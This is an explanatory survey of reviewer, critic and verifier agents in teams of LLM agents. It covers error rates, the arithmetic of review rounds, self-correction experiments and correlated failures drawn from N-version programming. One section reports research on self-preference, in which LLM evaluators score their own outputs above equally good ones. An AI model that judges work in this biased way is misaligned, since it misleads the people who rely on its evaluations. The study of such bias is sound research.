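# Reviewer, critic and verifier agents in teams of AI agents

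## What a reviewing agent does and how its value is measured

A reviewer agent is a program, built on a large language model, that checks the work of another such program. A language model only produces text, and it becomes an agent when it runs inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, runs the actions it chooses and determines when the work is finished. Developers who set several agents to one task usually have some produce work and others check it. Checking takes time and money, and it can also do harm, since an agent that receives an objection to correct code may break the code while trying to fix it. Whether a reviewer is worth having therefore has to be measured, using a handful of rates.

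### The roles in a small team

Suppose a team has to write a function that returns the median response time of a web server. The *author agent* writes code that sorts the measurements and returns the middle one. This works for lists of odd length, but the median of an even-length list is the mean of the two middle values. The *reviewer agent*, which many papers call a critic, reads the code and points out this error in writing. The *tester* runs the function on 10, 20, 30 and 40 and gets 30 instead of 25. The *judge* looks at the code, the objection and the test result, and accepts or rejects the function. If the judge rejects it, the harness sends the function back to the author with the objection, and the author revises it.

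The reviewer's objection is one model's opinion of another model's code. The tester's 30 is the output of an interpreter that ran the program, though the expected 25 also needed a source, which is called the test oracle. The judge returns a yes or a no, without advice. *Verifier* is the broader term for anything that accepts or rejects an output, whether a model, a test suite or a proof checker.

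These roles entered agent systems in 2023. In *MetaGPT*, Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023) simulated a software company with five roles, including a quality-assurance engineer who wrote test cases. They added code execution after their first review step missed errors. *ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) split testing into code review, done by reading the code, and system testing, done by running the program. Self-Refine, also from 2023, had a single model criticise and revise its own output. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) divides this loop into response, feedback and refinement.

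One agent often holds several roles. A MetaGPT reviewer prompt reproduced in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) calls for numbered comments, a list of fixes and then a verdict, either LGTM ("looks good to me") or LBTM ("looks bad to me"). *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested a critic that both reviews and tests. It starts in a new session, inspects what the author agent made, runs its own checks without permission to change the files, and returns its findings for the author agent to act on. Averaged over seven coding models, four versions of this arrangement raised the share of solved tasks by 5.9 to 9.5 percentage points on tasks from Terminal-Bench, which agents carry out at a command line, and by 3.9 to 6.6 points on tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which are real software issues. Accuracy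 fell in some individual cases. For example, the version with the best average on Terminal-Bench lowered the accuracy of one model, GLM-5.2, by 3.4 points on SWE-bench Verified.

### Two errors and two rates

A checker can err by passing work that is wrong (*false acceptance*) or by rejecting work that is correct (*false rejection*). Both reviewers and testers make false rejections. *ExeCRE* (2026) describes a solution to a LeetCode programming problem that passed both the public and the hidden tests but failed a set of machine-generated tests, because the reference program behind those tests was unreliable.

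*Recall* is the share of wrong work that the reviewer flags or, if the reviewer lists individual defects, the share of the defects that it finds. *Precision* is the share of its objections that are right. For example, a reviewer that rejects 60% of wrong functions and 10% of correct ones has a recall of 60% and a false-rejection rate of 10%. If it reviews 1,000 functions of which 700 are correct, it rejects 180 wrong functions and 70 correct ones, so its precision is 180 out of 250, or 72%. If 950 of the 1,000 are correct, the same reviewer rejects 30 wrong functions and 95 correct ones. Its precision drops to 24% because there are far fewer wrong functions to find and more correct functions to reject by mistake.

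Recall, the share of wrong answers that a reviewer flags, is nearly useless on its own, because a reviewer that rejects everything has a recall of 100%. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, found a milder case of this on 100 olympiad mathematics problems. A model that reviewed its own solutions flagged 85% of the wrong ones, while a reviewer from another model family flagged only 56%. But the self-reviewer also rejected 18 of the 52 correct solutions, against one for the other reviewer, so its precision was about 69%, compared with about 96%. Accuracy rose by 12 points with the other reviewer and by 6 with self-review, and the smaller gain could not be distinguished from chance in a sample of that size. For the same reason, *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports recall alongside specificity, the share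 of correct answers that the check leaves alone.

Papers can differ in which outcome they call positive. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) counts acceptance as the positive result, so a "false positive" is an incorrect solution that the verifier accepts, and precision is the share of accepted solutions that are correct. This usage suits a verifier that chooses among many attempts.

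### The value of one review round

Neither rate says how much correct work the team delivers in the end, because that also depends on what the author does with an objection. Let p be the share of the author's work that is correct at first. The reviewer falsely rejects a share f of this correct work, and a false rejection spoils it with probability d, since an author sometimes follows bad advice and sometimes resubmits what it had. The part that survives is p(1 − f·d). The remaining share of the work, 1 − p, is wrong. The reviewer catches a share r of it (r is its recall), and a justified rejection leads to a correct repair with probability g. That adds (1 − p)·r·g. Wrong work that the reviewer passes stays wrong, and so does work that the author revises into a different wrong version. Together:

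final accuracy = p(1 − f·d) + (1 − p)·r·g

The table applies this to the reviewer from the last example (f = 0.1 and r = 0.6) and an author with d = 0.5 and g = 0.5.

| Per 1,000 functions | p = 0.70 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct at first | 700 | 950 |
| Correct functions that the reviewer rejects | 70 | 95 |
| Correct functions that the revision spoils | 35 | 47.5 |
| Wrong at first | 300 | 50 |
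| Wrong functions that the reviewer rejects | 180 | 30 |
| Wrong functions that the revision repairs | 90 | 15 |
| Correct after the review round | 755 | 917.5 |

The same reviewer raises accuracy from 0.70 to 0.755 for the weak author in the first column but lowers it from 0.95 to about 0.918 for the strong author in the second. Under the formula, a reviewer that rejects everything (f and r both at 1, with d and g still at 0.5) leaves the team at 50% accuracy whatever the author's skill.

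A round breaks even when repairs equal losses:

(1 − p)·r·g = p·f·d

Solving this for p gives r·g / (r·g + f·d), which here is 0.30 / 0.35, or about 0.857. An author that is right more often than that would do better without this reviewer.

Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, derives the same accounting with two rates instead of four. The correction rate corresponds to r·g and the corruption rate to f·d. To break even, the correction rate must be p/(1 − p) times the corruption rate, which is 3 times at p = 0.75 and 19 times at p = 0.95. In the second column of the table, where false rejections spoil 5% of correct functions, the team would have to repair 95% of its wrong functions to break even. Reducing false rejections is more realistic. If the reviewer rejected about 3% of correct functions instead of 10%, the round would break even at p = 0.95 with no other improvement.

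Even strong models can spoil more answers than they repair. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-70B got about 89% of a set of yes-or-no reading questions right at first, then repaired 122 answers and spoiled 159 when asked to reconsider. Zhang also gives a formula for the value of a revision that weights spoiled and repaired answers differently and subtracts a penalty for the extra computation. If a spoiled function counts twice as much as a repaired one, the break-even point in the example drops from 0.857 to 0.75. A team that maintains working software might reasonably choose such a weight.

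The loss in the second column comes from revising rejected work. A harness can instead discard whatever the reviewer rejects and have the author try again from scratch. With unlimited tries, the system's accuracy equals the share of accepted work that is correct, and Lu and colleagues call the improvement over the author's own accuracy the *verifier gain*. With the example's reviewer, the gain is 14 points at p = 0.70 and still about 2.7 points at p = 0.95, because a false rejection only leads to another attempt.

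*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, by Yang, Zhang and colleagues, gives a formula for what happens when the team repeats the round. The gap between current accuracy and a fixed limit shrinks by a constant factor each time. If the four rates stay the same, that limit is the break-even point. The author that starts at 0.70 rises to 0.755, 0.791 and 0.814, the one that starts at 0.95 falls to 0.918, 0.896 and 0.883, and both end up near 0.857. Constant rates are a strong assumption. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that one DeepSeek model gained almost nothing after its first round of reflection, while GPT-3.5 and a Claude model kept improving through the third.

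The rates also depend on the author. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* hypothesises that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors. Calculation slips made up 62% of the errors of GPT-3.5, now an old model, but only 22% of DeepSeek's, which lay more in set-up and logic and were harder to repair. *Variation in Verification* (2025) adds that verifiers find the errors of stronger authors harder to spot. So r and g probably fall as the author improves, and the example above, which holds them fixed, if anything overstates the value of reviewing a strong author's work. When p is high because the tasks are easy, this is offset to some degree by a lower f, since verifiers recognise correct answers better on easy problems.

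Measuring a reviewer's value requires recording each piece of work before and after review and marking both versions by the same rule. Total scores are not enough, because they don't show how many answers the review repaired and how many it spoiled. Reitich cites a published result in which GPT-4 went from 191 correct answers out of 200 to 183 after one round of self-correction. The model could have spoiled eight answers and repaired none, or spoiled 17 and repaired all nine of its errors. A developer would want to respond to those two cases quite differently. A model's rates of repairing and spoiling work are also not fixed. In one of Reitich's experiments, a model revising 357 working programs broke 28 of them, but it broke 100 when its input also contained material from a second model.

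### Whether checking is easier than producing

Much of the case for reviewer agents rests on the intuition that judging work takes less skill than producing it. If so, a reviewer no stronger than the author can still catch most errors and rarely reject good work.

For some tasks, checking an answer is clearly easier than producing one. Checking a completed Sudoku only requires looking for repeated digits in nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes, while solving the puzzle may take a long search. *RLVE* (2025) uses this difference to build training exercises with a checker that needs the rules but no solver. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) calls easy checking combined with hard generation the hallmark of NP-hard problems, a large class for which nobody has a method that is fast in every case.

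Language models may have a further advantage as checkers, because a verdict is a choice between two words, whereas a full answer is a long series of choices, each of which can go wrong. *The Future of Facts* (2026) likens this to the difference between picking a name out of a list and recalling it. *Hard2Verify* (2025) provides some support. Models checked their own solutions to open-ended mathematics problems step by step, and they judged a larger share of the steps correctly than they had written correctly. However, a checker that approved every step would agree with the human annotators on all the correct steps and no others, so its score would equal the share of steps written correctly. Scoring higher than that shows that the models have some ability to tell correct steps from incorrect ones, but not how much.

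The advantage shrinks when checking requires the same knowledge as answering. Lu and colleagues compared 37 models on nine sets of tasks and found larger gains from verifiers on Sudoku, logic puzzles and school mathematics than on questions of science or general knowledge. A reviewer that cannot identify the enzyme a question is about has little basis for rejecting a confident wrong answer.

Checking an answer can even be harder than producing one. An author needs only one right answer and can pick an easy one where many exist, while a checker has to judge whatever it is given, including borderline cases. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) illustrates this with graphs, which are networks of points and lines. Anyone can draw two different graphs, but it can be very hard to establish that two large graphs supplied by someone else are not the same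 graph with its points relabelled. Similarly, an author can choose a plain way to write a median function, but a reviewer may have to check a convoluted one.

Reviewers and testers can also miss a requirement that nobody wrote down, because it is as hard for them to notice as it was for the author to foresee. Suppose the server log records every timed-out request as −1. The median function should drop those entries, but the request does not mention them and the author did not think of them. The reviewer can compare the code with the request line by line and find no fault, and the tester, working from the same request, will not put a −1 in its test list. To object, one of them would have to ask what real server logs contain, which the author did not do.

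An omission is easier to catch when the request states the requirement. Zhang and colleagues describe a run in which an author agent inspected the files it had generated and counted their rows, but missed that the task specified a direction for the links between variables. When another run added an instruction to verify its work, the agent went back to that requirement, corrected the file and passed. Rereading the task was enough because the task contained the answer. For the −1 in the server log, the team would need a sample of the real data or a person who has seen it.

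## A model reviewing its own work

The simplest reviewer to set up is the author agent itself, since asking a model to check its answer takes only one more message. The content of that message matters a lot. If the author of the median function is told only "check your code", it has the same request, code and knowledge as before, so any correction has to come from a second reading. If the message also includes a failed test, in which the function returned 30 instead of 25, the model has information it lacked when it wrote the code. A developer might also show a model two median functions, one of them its own, and ask which is better. This task involves no revision, but the model may favour its own function. Papers discuss these tasks under headings such as "self-correction" and "self-evaluation", but a model that does well at one of them can do badly at another.

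### Revising without new evidence

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, introduced the term *intrinsic self-correction* for revision that a model does without feedback from tools, people or other models. In three separate prompts, they asked a model a question, told it to review its answer, and asked for a new answer in light of the review. They allowed at most two rounds of review. The questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics), CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts). The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

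| Model and questions | First answer | Review stops when the answer is right | No answer key, one round | No answer key, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
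| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

The column in which review stops at the right answer repeats the method of two earlier papers that had reported large gains. After each attempt, a program compared the answer with the answer key and ended the review if the two matched. In the formula from the previous section, this sets the false-rejection rate f to 0 and the recall r to 1, so accuracy can't fall. Even guessing would raise it. If a question has five options and a guesser gets up to two more tries after a wrong answer, never repeating an option, it finds the right one 60% of the time, compared with 20% for a single guess. Huang and colleagues objected that anyone who has the answers has little reason to ask the model. When they removed the key and let the model decide whether to keep its answer, accuracy after two rounds was lower than at the start in every row. GPT-4's drop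 on GSM8K after one round is the published result that Reitich cites.

Some of the damage came from the wording of the review prompt. In one example, GPT-3.5 correctly worked out that a man who eats two yogurts a day, at four for $5, spends $75 in 30 days. When it was then prompted to "find problems with your answer", it replied that it had made a mistake. GPT-4-Turbo did better with more neutral wording. When it was asked only to verify whether its answer was correct, its score on GSM8K went from 91.5% to 91.0%, a difference of one question in 200. Llama-2, a weaker model, still fell from 62.0% to 41.5% over two rounds with the same wording. For the better models of 2023, neutral self-review on school mathematics was closer to useless than to harmful, though each round required two more calls to the model.

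Huang and colleagues raised two further objections to earlier results. The first is that self-review uses several responses, so it should be compared with a simpler method that uses the same number. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that debated for two rounds produced nine responses and scored 83.0% on GSM8K, while a majority vote over nine separate answers scored 88.2%. The second objection is that a weak first prompt can make self-review look more useful than it is. In a writing task taken from the Self-Refine paper, the model had to use 20 to 30 given concepts, but the first prompt did not clearly ask for all of them. Self-review raised the share of concepts used from 53.0% to 61.1%. When the first prompt did ask for all the concepts, the model used 81.8% of them in its first response, and self-review then lowered the share to 75.1%.

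The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* generalised the last objection, arguing that a test of self-correction should start from the best first answer that the available information allows. If a system uses a search engine only in the review step, for example, its gain may come from the search, which could have improved the first answer too. Using a code interpreter only in review is fair, because there is nothing to run until the model has written some code. Judging papers up to May 2024 by this standard, the survey found no reliable evidence that prompting a model to criticise itself helps on general tasks. It found that self-correction did work with reliable external feedback, with large-scale training for it, and on a few unusually suitable tasks, such as those whose answers have parts that a model can check separately.

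### Finding the error and repairing it

When a model fails to correct its own work, it may have missed the error or found it and been unable to fix it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, tested the two abilities separately. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that the model PaLM 2 had written for tasks such as sorting words and multi-step arithmetic, and labelled the first wrong step in each, if there was one. Five models then had to identify that step or answer that there was none. GPT-4 did best, with 52.9% accuracy, even though the errors were clear enough that people without special expertise agreed almost perfectly on where they were. When the researchers instead told a model where the error was and had it continue from that point, results improved on all five tasks, and few correct answers became wrong.

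Closer checking also brought more false alarms. Models that judged each step separately, with written reasoning, were much worse at recognising flawless solutions than models that judged the whole solution at once. Tyen and colleagues suggest that each extra judgment gives the model another chance to object. If a reviewer wrongly objects to 5% of correct steps, and its errors are independent, it will find fault with about 40% of flawless ten-step solutions.

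PaLM 2 wrote all the solutions, so four of the five models were reviewing another model's work. Their low scores therefore reflect a general weakness in finding errors rather than a particular difficulty in finding their own. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) similarly reports that models struggled to locate mistakes in students' solutions, even when given a reference solution.

### Newer models and CorrectBench

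All of these experiments from 2023 used models that are now obsolete, and later results are more favourable to self-review. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark called CorrectBench and tested 11 correction methods on roughly 100 questions from each of seven datasets. Averaged over several models, Self-Refine raised accuracy from 86.5% to 91.7% on GSM8K, from 75.1% to 81.8% on harder mathematics problems, and from 18.6% to 40.7% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Other methods did badly. Reflexion, which is designed to use outside tools, lowered accuracy on GSM8K by almost 19 points when run without them.

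Huang and colleagues' objections apply to some of these gains. On GSM8K, asking the model to reason step by step in its first answer gave 92.0%, so a better first prompt would have gained at least as much as the review did. The 18.6% on GPQA is also suspiciously low, since blind guessing would score 25% if the benchmark kept GPQA's usual four options. Part of that improvement may come from repairing a bad prompt or answer format. The harder mathematics problems are better evidence for self-review, because step-by-step prompting scored only 72.6% on them.

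Tie and colleagues also measured how often review corrected and spoiled Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. With CoVe, in which the model checks its own draft without outside tools, it corrected 52.1% of its wrong answers on HotpotQA and spoiled 6.7% of its right ones. At these rates, the gains and losses cancel out when 0.521 / (0.521 + 0.067), or about 88.6%, of first answers are right. Claude's first answers were right 88.3% of the time, so review would barely change its accuracy. On GPQA, where only 32.3% of its first answers were right, it corrected 31.6% of the wrong ones and spoiled 8.1% of the right ones, which implies a gain of about 19 percentage points.

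Reasoning models, which write out long intermediate working before they answer, seem to gain less from an added round of review. Tie and colleagues describe the gains as marginal and attribute this to the checking that the models already do in their working. Their evidence is weak because it rests mainly on DeepSeek-V3, which stayed close to its starting accuracy but which other researchers class as a non-reasoning model. The reasoning model QwQ-32B gained on most datasets, but its first scores were so low (19.9% on a set of short programming tasks) that some other fault may have been involved. An experiment that planted errors in reasoning models' answers provides more direct evidence that they correct themselves while working.

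### The self-correction blind spot

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, asked whether models leave errors uncorrected because they cannot correct them or because they do not try. He put the same error in two places. In one version, a user's message contains the question "What is 1 + 1?" followed by the wrong answer 3, and the model replies. In the other, the user asks only the question, and the wrong answer appears as the beginning of the model's own response, which the model then continues. Tsui used trivial questions like this one, school mathematics problems with planted errors, and harder problems with errors that language models had really made. He defined the *self-correction blind spot* as:

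blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's response) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A value of 0 means where the error appears makes no difference, and a value of 1 means the model never recovers from an error in its own response. The average over 14 non-reasoning models was 0.645. These models often corrected the same error in a user's message, so they did not lack the knowledge to correct it.

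Training seems to be the main cause. Datasets for teaching models to follow instructions consist mostly of polished answers, and a typical example contains no "wait" or "however" that introduces a correction. Examples written by reasoning models contain dozens. Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from reasoning models, few of them mathematical. The model then solved 55.6% of the school mathematics problems when the error was in the user's message and 36.3% when the error was in its own response. Its blind spot was therefore about 35%, down from 97% before the training.

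Adding the word "Wait" after the error, with no training, reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Qwen3-32B recovered from 4.5% of the errors in its own response with its reasoning mode switched off. It recovered from 79.3% with "Wait" added, and from 89.4% with reasoning switched on.

The 64.5% figure doesn't apply to newer reasoning models, in which Tsui found a small or even negative blind spot. It is still relevant to a team that switches reasoning off to save money. The blind spot also wasn't limited to small open models, since Claude Sonnet 4, released in 2025, had one of 41.4%. The experiment doesn't show how large the effect is in today's strongest models.

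The experiment also differs from self-review in an agent team. Nobody asked the model to check anything, so the experiment measured whether a model corrects itself unprompted in the middle of an answer. A harness that asks an agent to review code it wrote starts a new turn, which may be enough to prompt a correction. The model also did not write the planted errors, which appeared where its own words normally would. Tsui therefore limits his claims to the role a text has in the conversation and makes none about authorship.

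He found that when errors the models had made and left uncorrected appeared in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models could have caught these in their own work, but they may have lacked the knowledge to recognise many of the rest. Moving the work into a new conversation would not help with those, and a different model may not help either if it makes the same mistakes.

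### Revising with test results

External feedback gives a model information that it can't get by rereading its own work. In *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops*, Zhang and Kothari (2026) took 32 LeetCode problems that four models had mostly failed and gave each model up to ten attempts per problem. After each failure, the model received the error message or the failing test with the expected output. The reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, kept improving over the rounds, while DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1-mini mostly levelled off after one or two. In a calibration run, DeepSeek-R1 solved 68.8% of the problems it tried within ten rounds, although it had solved none of the 32 on its first attempt.

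It is unclear how much the feedback contributed to this, because Zhang and Kothari compared up to ten tries with feedback to a single try, not to ten fresh attempts without feedback. A model that starts over ten times will also solve some problems it failed on the first try, particularly if the researchers chose those problems because models had failed them.

Breaking the results down by error type shows more clearly what feedback does. The table combines results from all four models. An error counts as fixed if the next version passed more tests, even if it still failed some.

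| Error reported to the model | Fixed in Python | Fixed in Java |
|---|---|---|
| Code does not compile | none occurred | 15 of 17 |
| Program crashes while running | 24 of 29 | 4 of 17 |
| Wrong output | 192 of 572 | 215 of 612 |
| Program too slow | 22 of 118 | 24 of 112 |

Compiler messages usually point to the faulty line. A wrong output shows that the program has a bug but not where it is, and a message that the program is too slow helps even less, because the fix is often a different algorithm. On one problem, DeepSeek-R1 received that message ten times in a row and never found a fast enough solution. The reasoning models fixed 52% to 60% of wrong-output errors, compared with 24% to 31% for the other models, which suggests that they are better at tracing a wrong output to its cause.

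A model that revises its work in response to good feedback can still break something else. In *CodeChat-Eval*, Guo, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues (2026) measured this risk when there was no error to correct. They gave eight models 542 small programming tasks, then asked for up to nine changes that should not have affected the program's behaviour, such as removing comments or avoiding recursion. The number of correct programs fell for every model, by 19.2% for GPT-5 Nano and 69.2% for Llama 3.1 8B. Changes to the underlying logic caused the most damage. The requests came from a simulated user, so the study did not test self-review, but a model reviewing its own code often requests the same kind of change. A harness that reruns the old tests after each revision can catch some of these errors.

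### Preferring one's own output

A model comparing its own work with someone else's may show *self-preference*, the tendency to judge its own output more favourably than equally good output from others. This is hard to measure because if GPT-4 picks its own summary over a weaker model's, its summary may simply be better. Researchers therefore need an independent measure of quality, such as human ratings, or an experiment in which favouritism and a real difference in quality would produce different results.

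*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested models on news summaries written by GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and humans. In the pairwise test, a model saw two summaries without their sources and chose the better one. The order alone changed GPT-4's choice in 25% of cases and Llama 2's in 89%, so the researchers ran each pair in both orders and averaged the probabilities the model gave to each summary. They also had models rate single summaries from one to five.

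The pairwise scores can show, without human ratings, whether quality alone explains how highly models score their own summaries. If model A's summaries are better than model B's and both models judge fairly, A might give its own summaries 0.7 against B's, and B would give its own 0.3, for a total of 1. If A gives its own 0.8 and B gives its own 0.4, the total is 1.2, and a difference in quality cannot explain the excess. Panickssery and colleagues found totals above 1 for each pair of models, so quality is not the whole explanation. However, the models may be favouring a style rather than favouring summaries because they wrote them. A model that likes short, dense summaries will write them and will also score them highly when others write them.

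The researchers also asked each model which of two summaries it had written, to find out whether models favour their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time. Training on 500 examples raised GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 above 90%, and the better a model became at recognising its summaries, the more strongly it preferred them. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the length of two texts, followed the same trend. In another test, the researchers labelled each summary with its source and then swapped the labels. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference to the summary labelled as their own. The swap made no clear difference on the other set, or for Llama 2 on either set.

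Panickssery and colleagues do not claim to have proved that models prefer their own text because they recognize it. They measure both recognition and preference by the model's confidence in a choice between two texts, so training that makes a model more confident in general could shift both. Recognition also depends on the material. They cite an earlier test with short fables in which GPT-4 picked out its own text less than half the time.

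Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, looked for the bias in a task where a program could check correctness. Models wrote texts under formal requirements, such as using only capital letters or including a certain word. When a text broke a requirement, the researchers generated a small edit and used a program to confirm that it met the requirement without breaking any other. Two models then decided whether to accept the edit, without being told that it had passed a check. One had written the text and was still in the same conversation, while the other came from a different model family and was seeing the text for the first time.

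On 85 texts by four mid-priced models, authors rejected 15.3% of the valid edits and newcomers rejected 20.4%. The experiment found no sign that authors defend their work, since the gap was −5.1 points (95% confidence interval −12.9 to +2.7). The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect, and Guey and Bougault say it could have missed one of up to about 13 points. The newcomers came from other model families, so the comparison also depends on how strict those families are. Rejection rates ranged from 8.8% to 43.6% among the newcomers but only from 13.7% to 17.5% among the authors.

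When the author models rejected an edit, they nearly always cited a fault in it. GPT-4o mini, itself one of the four author models, classed 38 of 39 rejections this way and one as a preference for the original. One author objected that an edit to a limerick added a required name but broke the rhyme scheme. The checking program tests only the formal requirements, so the author may well have been right.

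The two experiments suggest that models favour their own work when they score by taste, where no fact settles which text is better and a model's writing habits can shape how it judges. They don't prove this, because they also differ in how much of its own text the model has to give up. Accepting a small edit keeps most of that text, while choosing another model's summary discards all of it. A cleaner test would show models two complete programs, one their own, and use hidden tests to establish which works. The self-reviewer in Tanveer's experiment showed little sign of favouring its own work on mathematics, which is checkable, and rejected about a third of its own correct solutions.

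If the bias does depend on taste, it is most likely to distort results where self-review looks most promising. Huang and colleagues note that models have successfully revised their own answers for style and safety. But if a team has a model polish its own report and then judge whether the report improved, the team may be measuring the model's preference for its own prose. Having another model or a person judge the report avoids this particular problem. When code has good tests, who wrote it matters less, and the more serious weakness of self-review is that the model may miss the error.

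## Why separate authors and reviewers make the same mistakes

A second agent is useful as a reviewer only if it notices errors that the author missed. Two agents that never exchange a message can still misread the same sentence of a request or forget the same special case. Software engineers encountered this problem long before language models existed, when they tested a technique called N-version programming, and their way of measuring it also applies to reviewers.

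### Separate teams and one million tests

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification without consulting each other. Every version runs on every input, and a voting program takes the majority's output as correct. A fault in one version does no damage as long as most versions handle that input properly. If each of three versions fails on 1% of inputs and the failures are statistically independent, two or more versions fail together on only about 0.03% of inputs. Having the teams work separately does not guarantee statistical independence, which requires that knowing one version failed on an input does not change the odds that another failed on it too.

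Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a version of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on one million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a reference program. Six versions never failed, and the average version failed on about 700 inputs. Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. Eight versions failed together on two of the inputs.

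Some of the shared faults were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not with the limited precision the program had to use. More than one student tested whether three points lie on a line by checking only for an angle of zero, forgetting that the points also lie on a line when the angle is 180 degrees. The common faults that Knight and Leveson analysed all involved students from both universities, so a shared teacher cannot explain them.

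Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and several of his former students disputed Knight and Leveson's result. They argued that the student programmers in the experiment had followed no rigorous process, that 200 tests were too few and that the program was too small. In their own experiment at UCLA, they had removed 82 faults before accepting the programs and found only one identical pair among them. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the 200 tests were in addition to the students' own testing, and that their programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. They also objected that counting identical faults does not test independence, since two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The UCLA specification was 64 pages long and prescribed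 algorithms, which left the programmers little room to differ. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a later study by a NASA-led group that included one of the critics, tested 20 other programs and also found that failures were not independent.

In Knight and Leveson's experiment, a single version failed on 700 inputs per million, and a vote among three versions failed on about 40. If the versions had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about one. An engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of roughly 40. That error matters for a system such as an aircraft's controls, where the standard is at most one failure per billion hours. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, added that experiments cannot establish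 independence at failure rates that low.

### Hard inputs are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already given a mathematical explanation that requires no contact between the teams. Inputs differ in difficulty. Almost any programmer's median function will work on five ordinary response times. More will fail on a list of even length, and most will fail on a server log in which −1 stands for a timed-out request. Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on input x. Two versions chosen separately both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

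E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

where E stands for the average and Var for the variance, a measure of how much θ differs between inputs. The first term is the joint failure rate that independence would predict. The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult and can never be negative, so versions drawn from the same pool can match independence at best.

For example, suppose θ is 0.5 on 10% of inputs and 0.01 on the rest. A single version fails on 5.9% of inputs. Two versions both fail on 0.1 × 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.0001, or about 2.5%, of inputs, compared with about 0.35% (0.059 squared) if their failures were independent. When one version fails, the chance that the second also fails is about 43%. A vote among three versions fails on 5.0% of inputs, compared with 1.0% if failures were independent. Adding more versions cannot reduce the rate below 5%, because the vote still fails half the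 time on the hard inputs.

The picture changes if the teams use different methods, as Littlewood and Miller showed in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989). Each method then has its own pattern of difficulty, θ_A and θ_B, and the joint failure rate becomes

E[θ_A·θ_B] = E[θ_A]·E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance, Cov, is positive when the two methods tend to fail on the same inputs and negative when inputs that are hard for one are easy for the other. Suppose both methods have the failure rates from the example, but the 10% of inputs that are hard for method A do not overlap with the 10% that are hard for method B. The two versions then fail together on only about 0.11% of inputs, which is less often than if their failures were independent. Two such methods are hard to find in practice. If two teams use different programming languages but both forget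 about timed-out requests, the covariance is still positive.

### What this means for a reviewer

A reviewer does not vote, but the same reasoning applies to it. Let a(x) be the chance that the author gets task x wrong, and m(x) the chance that the reviewer misses an error in that task. The share of all work that is wrong and still passes is

E[a·m] = E[a]·E[m] + Cov(a, m)

Dividing this by E[a] gives the share of the author's errors that the reviewer misses, which is 1 minus the reviewer's recall. The recall that matters to a team is therefore the one measured on its own author agent's errors. If a and m both follow the pattern of θ in the example, a researcher who plants errors evenly across tasks will measure a recall of about 94%. The same reviewer has a recall of about 57% on the author's real errors, which cluster in the hard tasks.

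This example is pessimistic because a reviewer may recognise some errors that it would have made as an author. Experiments are needed to measure how large the covariance is between real models.

### Models that choose the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers of over 350 models. Most of their data came from two leaderboards, which publicly rank models on the same multiple-choice questions. On HELM, which had 71 models and four options per question, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

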